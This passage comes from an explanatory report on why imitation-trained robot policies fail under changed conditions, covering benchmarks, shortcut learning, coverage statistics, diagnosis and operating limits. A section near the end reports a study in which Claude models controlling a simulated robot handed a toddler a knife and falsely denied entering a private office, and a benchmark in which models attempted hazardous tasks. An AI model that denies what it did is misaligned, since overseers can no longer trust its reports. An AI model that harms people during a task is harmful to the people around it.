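| BC-VIT-T | 50% | 34% | 74% | 64% |
| OpenVLA | 66% | 54% | 54% | 54% |

The drops of 67%, 35%, 34% and 54% are relative, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as 50%. They also cover only the tasks on which the policy did worse. If the other tasks are counted as unchanged, the average drops over all 44 tasks are about 46%, 23%, 17% and 36%, and any improvements would make them smaller.

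Leaving out those tasks can also make random variation look like harm. If a tester ran the same policy twice under identical conditions, some tasks would score lower the second time, and the average over just those tasks would show a drop. The evidence of harm is weakest for BC-VIT-T, because only half of its tasks got worse. For the other three policies, about two thirds of tasks got worse, and the drops became larger and more common with two or three changes at once.

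Yang and colleagues then tried to solve the problem with more data. They replayed the 2,000 original demonstrations in 1,727 changed scenes and kept the replays that still succeeded, which gave them 57,000 demonstrations. Only one of the four policies improved, and two got worse. The researchers suggest that the policies had trouble learning from such varied images, and that nobody can record every combination of leftovers. Each replay repeated an old movement, so the extra data varied only what the robot saw. The experiment doesn't show whether new human demonstrations in the changed scenes would have helped.

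### How success falls with distance

*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (August 2026) measures how performance changes as objects move away from their usual places. The experimenters trained π0.5 in different ways on three tasks from LIBERO's Long suite. One policy learned from a single demonstration. Another started from that demonstration and then practised by itself, learning only from whether each attempt succeeded. A third learned from 50 human demonstrations. The experimenters then shifted the objects by 5, 10 or 20 cm and turned them slightly.

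| Training | Usual positions | 5 cm shift | 10 cm shift | 20 cm shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 13% | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| One demonstration and practice | 86% | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| 50 human demonstrations | Similar to practice | 79% | 63% | 25% |

The last two policies did about equally well with objects in their usual places but were 28 points apart when the objects were moved 10 cm, a difference that an ordinary test would not have revealed.

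The experimenters trained π0.5 on 50 successful attempts by the practised robot, as if they were demonstrations. The new policy did even worse with shifted objects than the practised one, so the number of demonstrations doesn't explain why the human demonstrations worked better. They covered a wider range of arm and object positions, which is the most likely reason. People may also move in ways that are easier to adapt to a new position.

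On one of the three tasks, though, the practised policy did better. It put a black bowl in a drawer in 70% of trials at 10 cm, compared with 45% for the policy with 50 human demonstrations. With only three tasks, it is hard to know how often human demonstrations would do better.

The robot could also extend its own training data by practising. For the other two tasks, the experimenters let it practise with shifts of up to 5 cm until it succeeded more than 60% of the time, and then did the same with 10 and 20 cm. Its success rate at 10 cm rose from 18% to 52%, compared with 72% for 50 human demonstrations. By then the robot had already practised with 10 cm shifts, so the improvement doesn't show that it generalises better beyond its training data.

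The kind of change mattered as well as the distance. When two objects swapped places, the practised policy's success rate fell from 89% to 0% over five tasks. It succeeded in 91% of trials with a differently shaped bowl, probably because the same grasp worked, but in less than 3% with new shapes of soup and sauce containers. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference.

### Falls measured on real robots

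π0.7 was trained on far more varied data than any of the policies in these simulated tests. As mentioned earlier, Ai and colleagues report that it often succeeds in more than 90% of trials on seen tasks, and in 60% to 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. The seen tasks include making espresso and building boxes, and the unseen ones include pressing down a French press and spinning a desk fan. Because the two ranges come from different tasks, the gap between them doesn't show what novelty costs on any one task. An unseen task may also be easier than making espresso, in which case the gap understates that cost.

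Ai and colleagues used short unseen tasks like these in the experiment on data variety described earlier. On every task they tried, removing the most varied 20% of the data hurt performance more than removing a random 20%.

Adding data of mixed quality doesn't always help. In a separate experiment on folding laundry, the researchers started with the best 30% of their demonstrations and gradually added slower and clumsier ones. A model given labels for speed and quality kept improving as the data grew, while a model without those labels could get worse. This may partly explain why varied data helped π0.7 but not the policies in *BOSS*, although the two studies also differ in model size and in what they varied.

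*Direct Action-Manifold Modeling for Efficient and Robust Bimanual Manipulation* (Wang, You and colleagues, October 2026) compared three policies on the upper body of a Fourier GR2 humanoid. The robot had to put an object in a container, wipe ink off a vase and pour beans. All three policies learned from the same 50 demonstrations per task and received a point cloud, a set of 3D points measured by a depth camera, instead of ordinary images.

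| Policy | Ordinary trials | New objects or lighting | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMAT, the new policy | 76 of 108 (70%) | 192 of 297 (65%) | 94 of 162 (58%) |
| DiTFlow3D | 52 of 108 (48%) | 119 of 297 (40%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| IDP3 | 43 of 108 (40%) | 106 of 297 (36%) | 9 of 162 (6%) |

New objects and lighting did little harm to any of the policies, but clutter made the two older policies fail almost every time. On the vase task, neither older policy succeeded in any of its 54 cluttered trials, while DMAT succeeded in 27. Some of these counts are calculated from the published totals and relative improvements.

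Since the training data were the same, the difference must come from the policies. DMAT keeps separate information about different parts of the point cloud, so it can attend to the vase and ignore the rest. The older method condenses the whole cloud into one summary, which changes whenever something else appears on the table. This explanation is plausible, but Wang and colleagues compared DMAT with and without this separate information only in ordinary trials, so they didn't test the explanation in cluttered scenes. They also used only two such scenes.

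### Which changes tend to hurt most

Across these studies, changes that require a different movement usually lower success rates more than changes in appearance do. A moved target, a new starting pose or a container that needs another grasp can bring the success rate close to zero, while new colours and background textures often lower it by a few percentage points. This is probably because behaviour cloning trains a robot to copy the movements in its demonstrations. A robot that has learned to ignore the colour of a bowl can repeat a movement it knows, but if the bowl is 20 cm from where it was in training, the robot needs a movement that may not be in its data.

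Camera position is the main exception. Moving the camera doesn't change the correct movement, but it was the most harmful change on average in LIBERO-Plus and among the most harmful in the toy kitchen. The policy computes the arm's movement from the image, and the correct relationship between the two changes when the camera moves. A wrist camera reduces the problem.

The studies disagree about several other changes:

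- **Starting pose.** A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus data scored 79.6% overall but only 30.3% with new starting poses, according to *AgenticRoboRL* (2026). ΔWAM succeeded in 96.2% of such trials.
- **Lighting.** It cost OpenVLA 72 points and a version of OpenVLA-OFT only 6.
- **Wording.** Rephrasing hardly affected π0.5 in LIBERO-PRO, but identifying an object by its location caused most trials to fail in the toy kitchen. Many LIBERO scenes make the task obvious without an instruction, whereas the toy kitchen included a scene with two possible tasks.

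These disagreements suggest that any kind of change can hurt some robots' performance and not others'. The effect depends on the policy's sensors and training data, and on whether the information that changed is useful for the test task.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

π0.7's 60% to 80% on unseen tasks and the 28% average with a moved camera in LIBERO-Plus do not show that a new task is easier than a new camera position. The first figure comes from a large model on real robots, and the second from ten older models in simulation. "Unseen" means that nobody deliberately collected data for the task, while the camera change is a measured departure from a fixed set of demonstrations.

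The possible size of a drop also depends on the starting success rate. OpenVLA succeeded in 76.5% of ordinary LIBERO trials, so it could lose at most 76.5 percentage points, while OpenVLA-OFT could lose 97. Relative drops avoid this limit but can make small differences look large, since a fall from 4% to 2% is a 50% drop. Helix 2.5's 56% in unfamiliar homes has no matching baseline, so its drop can't be calculated.

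Even two scores on LIBERO-Plus may not be comparable. *ELMO* (2026) notes that some of the benchmark's instructions contain leftover text from file names, such as a camera identifier, and its experimenters removed this text before testing. A tester who leaves it in changes the instruction along with the camera. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) used a 15% sample of the tasks. Some scores count every task equally, and others may average the seven kinds of change. This choice alone matters little for the version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus data, which scores 79.6% when every task counts equally and 80.7% when the seven kinds are averaged. But π0.5 scored 83.9% in Zhao and colleagues' test and 85.7% in the comparison in *ΔWAM*, and that 1.8-point difference is as large as the lead reported for some new models.

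*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) deals with some of these problems by running every policy in the same test set-up and measuring the change from that policy's ordinary score. This makes the falls easier to compare between policies, but only for the changes in that benchmark. LIBERO-Plus, for example, has no category for table height, although a difference of a few centimetres cut a real robot's success rate from about 65% to about 10% in the test described earlier. A model that scores 88% on LIBERO-Plus could still fail every trial at the canteen's 95 cm table.

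## Why is it unsafe to assume that the training data cover the deployment?

The canteen's manager might reasonably ask whether anyone needs to test a 95 cm table, since robot training corpora are now huge. Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a public collection of recordings from many laboratories, has more than a million episodes, and companies have private collections as well. The manager could argue that with so many rooms on record, surely one has a high table, so the robot has already learned to deal with one.

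This argument has some merit. The search for π0.7's air-fryer episodes showed that a corpus can contain useful examples that its owners don't know about, and varied data clearly help robots with new tasks. But a recording of a high table is enough only if it also resembles the canteen in the other ways that matter and the policy has learned the right thing from it.

### One corpus made of many small ones

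*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined how varied OXE is, using 27 of its sub-datasets that developers had picked for quality. Each sub-dataset comes from a separate project, usually with its own robot, room and tasks.

To measure variety, they turned the first image of each episode into an embedding of length 1 and calculated

diversity = 1 ÷ average of exp(−t d²) over pairs of images,

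where d is the distance between two embeddings and t sets how close they must be to count as similar. With t = 20, a pair of identical images contributes 1 to the average and a pair of unrelated images contributes almost nothing. The score is therefore roughly 1 divided by the share of pairs that are near-duplicates. If one pair in ten is nearly identical, the score is about 10.

All the sub-datasets scored far below the photo collections that developers use to train vision models. Even DROID, whose creators aimed for variety, scored several orders of magnitude lower. The score penalizes robot data because the first images from one laboratory are bound to look alike if the camera and table stay in place, but the policy still learns from those images.

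The sub-datasets also have little in common. Their images form separate clusters, whereas images from different photo collections overlap. Of 182,158 tasks in OXE, only 165 appear in more than one sub-dataset. This count understates the overlap, since two laboratories may word the same task differently. Xing and colleagues found that the instructions are similar in meaning across sub-datasets. Many instructions are to pick up, open or close something.

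A high table in OXE therefore probably appears with one laboratory's camera, one gripper and a narrow set of tasks. A dataset can contain every value of every factor and still lack a customer's combination of them, as the pairwise counts for the cup robot showed.

### How a shortcut forms

Missing combinations matter more because policies don't always learn what the demonstrator was responding to. Suppose one laboratory films from the left and always moves cups, while another films from the right and always moves plates. A policy trained on data from both laboratories can choose the object by following the instruction or by recognising the camera view, and both methods fit the data perfectly. Choosing by the view is a shortcut, meaning that the policy relies on something that has no bearing on the correct action.

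Xing and colleagues measure how strongly the data invite a shortcut. Let u be a factor that determines the correct action, such as the requested object, and v one that doesn't, such as the camera view. H is entropy, here in bits, and the mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other. The strength of the link is

2 I(u, v) ÷ (H(u) + H(v)),

which is 0 if the factors are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large sub-datasets that share no objects and no views, this equals

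4 ÷ (C + 4),

where C adds up the entropies of the objects and of the views within each sub-dataset. With one object and one view per laboratory, C is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common objects and four equally common views in each, all four entropies are 2 bits, so C is 8 and the link falls to a third.

This formula can overstate how much protection variety gives. In both cases I(u, v) is exactly 1 bit, because the view identifies the laboratory an image came from. In the second case, a policy can rule out half of the eight objects without using the instruction.

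The link can weaken further if the sub-datasets share objects and views. Xing and colleagues give an upper bound on the link that reaches zero once both sub-datasets contain all the same values, but the bound fails if the proportions differ. Suppose the first laboratory moves a cup in 90% of its episodes and a plate in the rest, and independently uses the left camera in 90%. In the second laboratory, both figures are 10%. Every pairing of object and camera occurs in the combined data, so the bound is zero, but 82% of the left-camera episodes involve the cup, and the link is about 0.32. A policy that ignored the instruction and chose the object by camera view would be right in 82% of the training episodes. Finding the canteen's combination in the corpus therefore doesn't show that the policy learned to handle it.

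Xing and colleagues suggest that networks use the camera view, even when the instruction is more reliable, because images differ much more between sub-datasets than instructions do, and networks tend to learn the simplest patterns first. They support this with a linear model in which, at the start of training, the adjustment to each factor's weight is proportional to that factor's covariance with the correct action. If the views in two sub-datasets are ten times as far apart as the instructions, the first adjustment to the view's weight is about ten times as large too, so the model starts relying on the view before it has learned much from the instruction.

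### Two bags and two cameras

Xing and colleagues then produced a shortcut on purpose. They trained a π0 model further on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all filmed by a left camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag on the plate, all filmed by a right camera. Both bags were on the table every time. They then tested the robot by giving it each instruction with the other camera's view, the same kind of test as test E for the cup robot.

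People watched each video and scored it 1 if the robot clearly carried out the wrong task, 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, and 0.5 if its behaviour was unclear.

| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with the cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, each with its own camera | 0.60 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third task filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| The same two tasks, plus generated images from the other camera's position | 0.15 | 55% |

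The percentages are consistent with 20 trials per row, ten for each swapped pairing. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 4 and 15 successes, but it could easily explain the difference between 11 and 15.

The demonstrations for the third task, putting paper in a basket, included no new recordings of either bag being moved. The swapped pairings used in the test were therefore still missing, but the robot handled them much better. Evidently, a missing combination does not always cause failure, provided the rest of the data train the policy to ignore the camera. Part of the gain might have come from having more demonstrations. Adding the same number of demonstrations from only one camera would have tested this.

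Policies with much more training data can make the same kind of mistake. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on OXE to put a spoon on a towel, a task from the Bridge sub-dataset. All three instead picked up a Coke can, a task that occurs only in another sub-dataset, RT-1. The experiment does not show which feature of the scene caused the error.

More variety can even make a shortcut worse. In simulated LIBERO tasks, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera viewpoints in the training data from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. MiniVLA's success rate on unfamiliar pairings of task and viewpoint dropped to zero, even though the second dataset was five times as varied when measured by the number of viewpoints. In their other simulations, they chose camera angles close to the point where policies begin to rely on the view, so the results show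 that shortcuts can form but not how common they are.

Training data can link a background to a task without anyone planning it. In one OXE sub-dataset, from a laboratory at Berkeley, people's activity changed the background over time while the operators moved from one task to the next, so the background became a clue to the task. A log that didn't record the background would not show this link.

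Some newer developers collect data more deliberately to avoid the problem. According to Xing and colleagues, π0.5 and Gemini Robotics used little OXE data and relied on collections in which the developers held some factors fixed and varied others systematically. This probably reduces shortcuts, but customers can't inspect those private collections to see which links remain.

### Equal scores, different policies

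Sometimes a wrong solution fits the training data as well as the right one. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training conditions. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used to start training, then determine which of these models the developer gets.

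One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of

β − 1/D,

where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal this difference but not β and D separately. For instance, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. The two versions fit the early data equally well. But at the peak of the epidemic, the first has about 30% of the population infectious at once and the second less than 5%.

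The toaster demonstrations have the same weakness, because they fit both a policy that looks for the slot and one that repeats a fixed movement.

D'Amour and colleagues also used real data to build 1,000 models that predicted the pressure inside people's eyes, partly from their genes. The models differed in which of several closely related genetic markers they used. They did about equally well on British participants, but their results for non-British participants varied much more. The rank correlation between a model's performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so picking the best model for British participants was almost no help with non-British participants.

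"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports experiments in which the same neural network was retrained several times with small changes, such as a new random seed. Fifty versions of one image-recognition model all had an accuracy close to 75.9% on ordinary test images. In every application studied, from image recognition to medical records, models with nearly equal ordinary scores performed differently on stress tests, although the differences were more obvious in some applications than in others.

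None of these models controlled a robot. In the earlier robot tests, the policies with similar nominal scores had different training data or designs, so those tests don't show how much changing only the random seed would matter.

Still, underspecification is a reason to be careful when retraining a policy. Suppose the cup robot works on tables up to 93 cm high, and the team then trains a new version on the same demonstrations. The new version may fail at 91 cm even if it succeeds as often as the old one at the nominal height of 75 cm.

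### The deployment keeps changing

Even if the training data covered the canteen on the day of installation, they might not cover it a year later. The kitchen buys taller cups, someone replaces a warm lamp with a white one, and the gripper's pads wear smooth. Staff start giving the robot jobs that nobody mentioned when they ordered it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes the variability that a robot meets in deployment as open-ended, so no list of conditions made in advance can be complete.

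Training data can fail to cover a new use even if the surroundings stay the same. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, found this in its safety training for Claude 4. The great majority of that training consisted of chat conversations without software tools. This had been enough for models that people mainly used for chatting, but it did not reliably teach Claude how to behave when it could act through tools. Similarly, training data that cover a robot carrying cups to a tray may not cover the same robot handing cups to people.

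### Why rare cases still matter

A case can be in the training data and still have little influence on the policy. Suppose 5 of 50,000 equally long episodes show a table above 90 cm. They contribute only 0.01% of the recorded pairs in the sum that behaviour cloning maximises, so a policy can score close to the best possible average while predicting the movements in those five episodes poorly. Rare episodes can be useful if they resemble common ones, but five episodes that require an unusual movement may teach the policy very little.

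Rare cases in the deployment are a separate problem, because a working robot does so many tasks. If 1% of tasks fall outside the data's coverage and the robot does 200 independent tasks a week, the probability of meeting at least one uncovered task in a week is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

If a robot does 200 tasks a week and its training data cover 99% of them, it meets two uncovered tasks a week on average. Raising coverage to 99.9% greatly reduces the chance that it meets at least one in a given week, but reduces that chance much less over a year.

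| Share of tasks outside coverage | Average number per week | Chance of at least one in a week | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 2% | 65% |

A robot can sometimes succeed at a task that its training data don't cover. π0.7 succeeds at 60% to 80% of unseen tasks. If the robot did as well on the 1% of its tasks that are uncovered, it would fail at least one of them in 33% to 55% of weeks. Most of these failures would be harmless, such as leaving a plastic cup on the table, but the developer can't choose which uncovered tasks come up.

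The calculation assumes that uncovered tasks are spread evenly and independently, but they often aren't. If one canteen in a hundred has a table the robot can't handle, 99 robots may never meet the problem while the other meets it on every task. The average share of uncovered tasks across all the canteens is still 1%. A developer looking only at the overall success rate would see almost nothing wrong, even though one customer's robot never works.

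Ordinary testing can miss cases this rare. If a tester runs 100 tasks picked at random from the deployment, there is a 37% chance that none falls in the uncovered 1%. Testing a suspected gap directly takes far fewer trials, but testers can only do this for gaps that someone has thought of.

### What if the robot can generalise?

There is good evidence that broadly trained policies often succeed at tasks for which nobody collected data. π0.7 succeeds on most of its unseen tasks, Figure's robots did chores in homes they had never been in, and the robot in the two-camera experiment could learn to handle pairings it had never seen. Someone who works on recent robots might therefore object that coverage is the wrong thing to worry about, and that a missing table height may not matter.

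A robot can succeed in conditions its training data don't cover, and a team can reasonably expect more from a broadly trained policy than from one trained on 50 demonstrations. But this makes the training data a worse guide to the robot's limits. If robots always failed outside their data, an engineer could find the limits in the collection log and keep the robot within them. Because robots sometimes succeed there, the real limits lie somewhere beyond the data and depend on what the policy learned.

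The results so far give little basis for guessing where the training data's coverage ends. The same camera change did not hurt π0's performance on the knife task but made it fail the carrot task every time. π0.7's success rate on unseen tasks is an average over the tasks its developers chose to test, so a customer with a different appliance can't tell from it whether the model will work with that appliance.

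Generalisation is therefore a good reason to run test B with some optimism. It doesn't tell the tester what would happen at 95 cm.

### Known and unknown hazards

Car makers face a similar problem. ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without any part breaking. For example, a camera may work as designed but fail to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. The standard sorts scenarios into four groups, based on whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them.

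If the tester finds that the cup robot presses its gripper into tables higher than 93 cm, that is a known hazardous scenario. The team can retrain the robot, limit its force or tell customers not to use tables that high. A 91 cm table may be just as dangerous under a lamp whose reflection disrupts the policy, but if nobody has tried it, it is an unknown hazardous scenario. The team can't design a safeguard specifically for a case it doesn't know about, so it can only look for such cases and add general protections such as a force limit.

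Under ISO 21448, engineers aim to make the groups of known and unknown hazardous scenarios small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. They reduce the known group by changing the system or restricting its use, and the unknown group by searching for hazards and testing. When the system fails a test, the result is useful because it moves a scenario from the unknown group to the known one.

Assuming that the training data cover the deployment means treating an unknown scenario as known to be safe. Even a matching episode in the corpus wouldn't justify this, because it shows only that a person once did the task safely, not that the policy can. The standard was written for cars, but its distinction between unknown scenarios and those known to be safe applies equally well to robot arms.

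### When the wrong answer is a movement

*AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that a wrong answer in a chat usually stays on the screen. A person can read it before doing anything, but a robot's output goes to its motors, and a glass may already be on the floor by the time anyone sees that the movement is wrong.

Many controllers act roughly like a spring between the arm's actual position and the position it has been told to reach, so the arm pushes harder when the policy makes a larger mistake, up to whatever limit the engineers have set. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, a target 3 cm below the table top produces a force of 60 newtons, about the weight of 6 kilograms. A target 6 cm below it produces twice as much.

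The policy may also give no warning that its output is unreliable. Behaviour cloning trains it to output a movement for every observation, and demonstrations rarely show an operator stopping because a scene looks unfamiliar. Some policies output probabilities that a program could check, but they can assign a high probability to the wrong movement.

Agia developed monitors that run alongside a policy to detect signs of failure. One kind checks whether the policy's behaviour is consistent over time, and another checks whether the task is making progress. Neither requires training on recordings of failures. A consistency check can catch a robot that keeps switching between plans, but it could easily miss one that has learned a shortcut, because it may reach for the wrong place smoothly every time. A progress check might detect this failure only after the gripper has closed on air or knocked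 something over.

### Claude in text and in a simulated robot

AI systems that did not learn by imitating robot operators can also behave well in one setting but not in another. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios. Each model first responded to the situations in text and was nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. It then controlled a simulated robot in the same situations.

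The models behaved much less safely with the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. Bhamidipaty and colleagues attribute the worse behaviour largely to the models' failure to understand their surroundings. That could explain the knife, but it can't fully explain the denials, since the model at least suspected the truth. The denials are also a reason not to rely on a robot's own account of what it did.

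Bhamidipaty and colleagues built the scenarios to expose failures, so 30 in 100 is not an estimate of how often a household robot would hand a child a knife. The Claude models are general-purpose models that take text and images, not policies trained on robot demonstrations, so the study doesn't provide evidence about drift or table heights. But it shows that a developer who had tested these models only in text would have badly overestimated their safety in a robot.

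RoboHarm, a September 2026 benchmark from the group Robocurve, tested three AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on real two-armed robots. Each model received instructions for five deliberately hazardous tasks. Popular AI reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, and 20 of those came from one model on one task. Someone who tested only that model on that task might have concluded that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) reports a higher rate of attempts than the roughly 93% of trials without an explicit refusal, so the two figures probably count different things.

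A robot may combine a language model with a learned policy. Anthropic found in other tests that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. If that controller is a policy trained by imitation, its training data still limit what the robot can do. For example, Claude might correctly decide that the cup belongs on the tray, but the gripper could still hit the 95 cm table.

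## What should follow a failed test?

Suppose the tester runs test B and the gripper hits the 95 cm table. The team could record demonstrations at that height, tell the canteen not to use such tables, or add a program that stops the robot when a failure seems likely. The right choice depends on why the robot failed, so the tester should find that out first.

### Finding the cause

The tester saves the video and the robot's commands, then repeats the trial without changing anything. One failure at 95 cm could be bad luck, but four failures in five trials almost certainly aren't.

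The tester next restores one factor at a time. If the robot failed test F, with the table at 95 cm and the cup 25 cm to the right, the tester first moves the cup back to the centre and leaves the table high. Then the tester lowers the table to 75 cm and puts the cup back on the right. If the robot succeeds both times, it can handle each change alone but not the two together. If it fails both times, either change is enough to cause a failure. Finally, the tester repeats test F, because a success would mean that something else had changed in the meantime.

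When a robot fails in a new home, the home may differ from the training rooms in eight ways at once. If only one difference caused the failure, testers can find it in about three rounds by changing half of the remaining possible causes back to match the training rooms and repeating the test each time.

Knowing that height causes the failure doesn't explain what the robot gets wrong. It may fail to see where the cup is, misunderstand the instruction or move badly.

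| Possible problem | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Move the cup 5 cm and run the robot again | The gripper goes to the same place as before |
| Understanding the instruction | Add a plate and ask for each object in turn | The robot picks up the same object both times |
| Movement | Start with the open gripper around the cup | The robot still can't lift the cup onto the tray |

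A policy may fail only part of a test. If the gripper follows the cup sideways but always stops 5 cm too low, the policy can find the cup in the image but may be repeating a height from its demonstrations. One network usually handles most of both vision and control, so an engineer can't just replace the vision component.

A team with hundreds of failures can sort them automatically. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a Gemini model to mark when each mistake became apparent in videos of failed trials and classify it as one of ten types, such as a failed grasp or a lack of progress. This cost about one cent per failed trial. The labels don't identify the cause of a mistake, so someone still has to restore the factors to find it.

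### Tracing a failure to demonstrations

Sometimes the cause lies in particular demonstrations. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, developed a method for finding them. The robot first runs some trials, each with a result R of 1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action in a trial and every recorded pair in a demonstration, a program estimates how much the action's log-probability would rise if the pair had slightly more weight in training. This number is the pair's influence on the action. Then

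score of a demonstration = average over trials of (R ÷ H) × (sum of its influences on the trial's actions),

where H is the number of steps in a trial. A demonstration scores well if it made the actions in successful trials more likely, and badly if it encouraged the actions in failed ones. The engineer can remove the lowest-scoring demonstrations and retrain.

In one experiment, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a larger container. In two thirds of the demonstrations, the demonstrator slid the bin into place, and in the rest, the demonstrator picked it up and moved it first. Agia and colleagues then redistributed the weight inside the bin, which no camera could show. This made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. After they used the scores to choose its training data, the policy succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials.

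In another task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, either horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls mostly appeared with a white background. When the tests had a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, and it succeeded in 44% of trials. The method gave low scores to demonstrations of horizontal pulls with a white background, and removing those demonstrations raised success to 84%. A rival method that compared successful and failed trials identified the stacked book as the cause instead. Each percentage comes from 25 trials, but gains of 40 points or more are unlikely to be due to chance.

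In both tasks, the training data already contained the movement the robot needed. If no demonstration has a table above 90 cm, deleting demonstrations is unlikely to teach the cup robot to work at a higher one. Calculating the scores also takes about as much computing as training the policy, and a person has to watch the low-scoring demonstrations to see what they have in common. Agia's dissertation combines this method with the run-time monitors mentioned earlier, so that engineers can detect a failure during deployment and look for its source in the data.

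### Collecting new demonstrations

Recording demonstrations in the condition where the robot failed often works, as it did in the retraining experiment with RoboART. But the factor with the lowest success rate isn't always the one where new data would help most. In *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) estimate how much new data would help for each factor before collecting it.

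They start with a dataset in which each demonstration varies one factor, such as lighting or camera position. To draw the curve for lighting, they remove all the lighting demonstrations and train a policy, then put them back in stages and train a new policy each time. They measure each policy's success across all the test conditions and fit

success = 1 − a(n + m)ᵇ,

where n is the number of lighting demonstrations, m is the number of others, a is positive and b is negative. About four points are usually enough. Extending the curve predicts what more lighting demonstrations would achieve.

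Suppose the cup robot's team has 120 demonstrations, including 30 that vary table height and 30 that vary lighting, and the robot succeeds in 60% of tests. If trained without the height demonstrations, it would succeed in 40%, and without the lighting ones, in 56%. By extending curves through these points, the team could predict that 100 more demonstrations would raise success to about 83% if they varied height, but only to 67% if they varied lighting.

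Zha and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, running 3,000 to 4,800 trials per policy with factor values that were not in the training data. To save work, they drew curves for pairs of factors and spent the whole budget on the best pair.

| How the new demonstrations were chosen | Average success with 20 more | Average success with 100 more |
|---|---|---|
| Best pair according to the curves | 54.9% | 66.9% |
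| Factor with the lowest success rate | 50.8% | 58.5% |
| Equal number for every factor | 48.1% | 55.4% |
| Re-Mix, an earlier weighting method | 45.0% | 47.2% |

On a real arm, the method beat the alternatives by up to 26 percentage points, but each policy had roughly 15 trials, so chance could explain much of any single gap. These tests also left out table height, because it was hard to change in the laboratory.

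The advantage can disappear when a team already has plenty of data. In a simulated peg-insertion task that started with 150 demonstrations, adding 100 more brought success to 45.3% when the curves determined how to divide them among the factors, and 28.1% when each factor got an equal share. Starting from 300, the results were 49.3% and 52.5%. The method also can't draw a curve for a factor that no demonstration varied, such as the colour of the cup robot's cup, which was always white. It therefore works better for dividing new demonstrations among factors that already vary than for covering one that doesn't.

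With five factors, the paired version requires training 12 policies, and testing each one 15 times on a real robot would take 180 trials. Zha and colleagues also built the curves without robot trials, using the similarity between each policy's embeddings of training images and of photos from the target conditions. In simulation, this led to about the same average success as building the curves from trials.

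Nie and colleagues also point out that retraining a robot to fix a failure with one unfamiliar bowl affects all the network's weights, so the team has to recheck everything the robot could already do. This rechecking matters because in Liao and colleagues' cup and pot experiments, new demonstrations made the robot perform worse in a few other conditions.

Nie and colleagues propose storing each new skill separately instead. A general AI model, GPT-6 Astra, uses a few demonstrations to write a strategy, the conditions in which it applies and a check of the result. The robot can then use the skill without retraining, and a person can test or repair each skill separately. The system succeeded in 92.4% of LIBERO-Plus trials, more than the retrained policies described earlier. But the model has to reason repeatedly during an unfamiliar task, which is slower than running an ordinary policy.

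### Restricting where the robot works

The team can also limit the robot to conditions in which it has passed its tests. Engineers of self-driving cars call such a set of conditions an operational design domain. A car's domain might include dry motorways in daylight and exclude snow.

The simplest way to write one is as a range for each factor, for example tables from 70 to 93 cm and cups up to 25 cm from the centre. But these ranges also permit a 93 cm table with the cup 25 cm to the right, even if the tester tried each limit only with the other factor at its base value. It is safer to list the combinations that the tests support. For the cup robot, the list might be:

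| Table height | Cup position | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| 70 to 90 cm | Up to 20 cm left or right | Front |
| 90 to 92 cm | Centre | Front |
| 70 to 90 cm | 20 cm left | Side |

The second row stops at 92 cm, although the robot passed at 93 cm, because an installer's measurement may be off by a centimetre. Each row should also state how many trials support it and their success rate.

Someone or something then has to enforce the limits. The installer can measure the table and enter its height, and the software can refuse to start if that height is not on the list of permitted heights. A depth camera can check the height again before each job, in case someone has swapped the table. A printed marker on the wall can show whether the camera has moved. Some limits, such as a rule against glass cups, depend on staff, and people forget rules or ignore them when they are busy.

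Restricting use takes the developer little time or money, but the customer gets a less useful robot. Sometimes the customer can change the setup instead. If the canteen raises the robot and its camera by 5 cm, the 95 cm table is at the same height relative to the robot as a 90 cm one was in training. The tester should still run some trials, since the background and lighting will look slightly different from the new height.

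The list can cover only factors that somebody thought of and can check, so it would not stop a robot that fails because of an unexpected reflection.

### Watching for failure while the robot works

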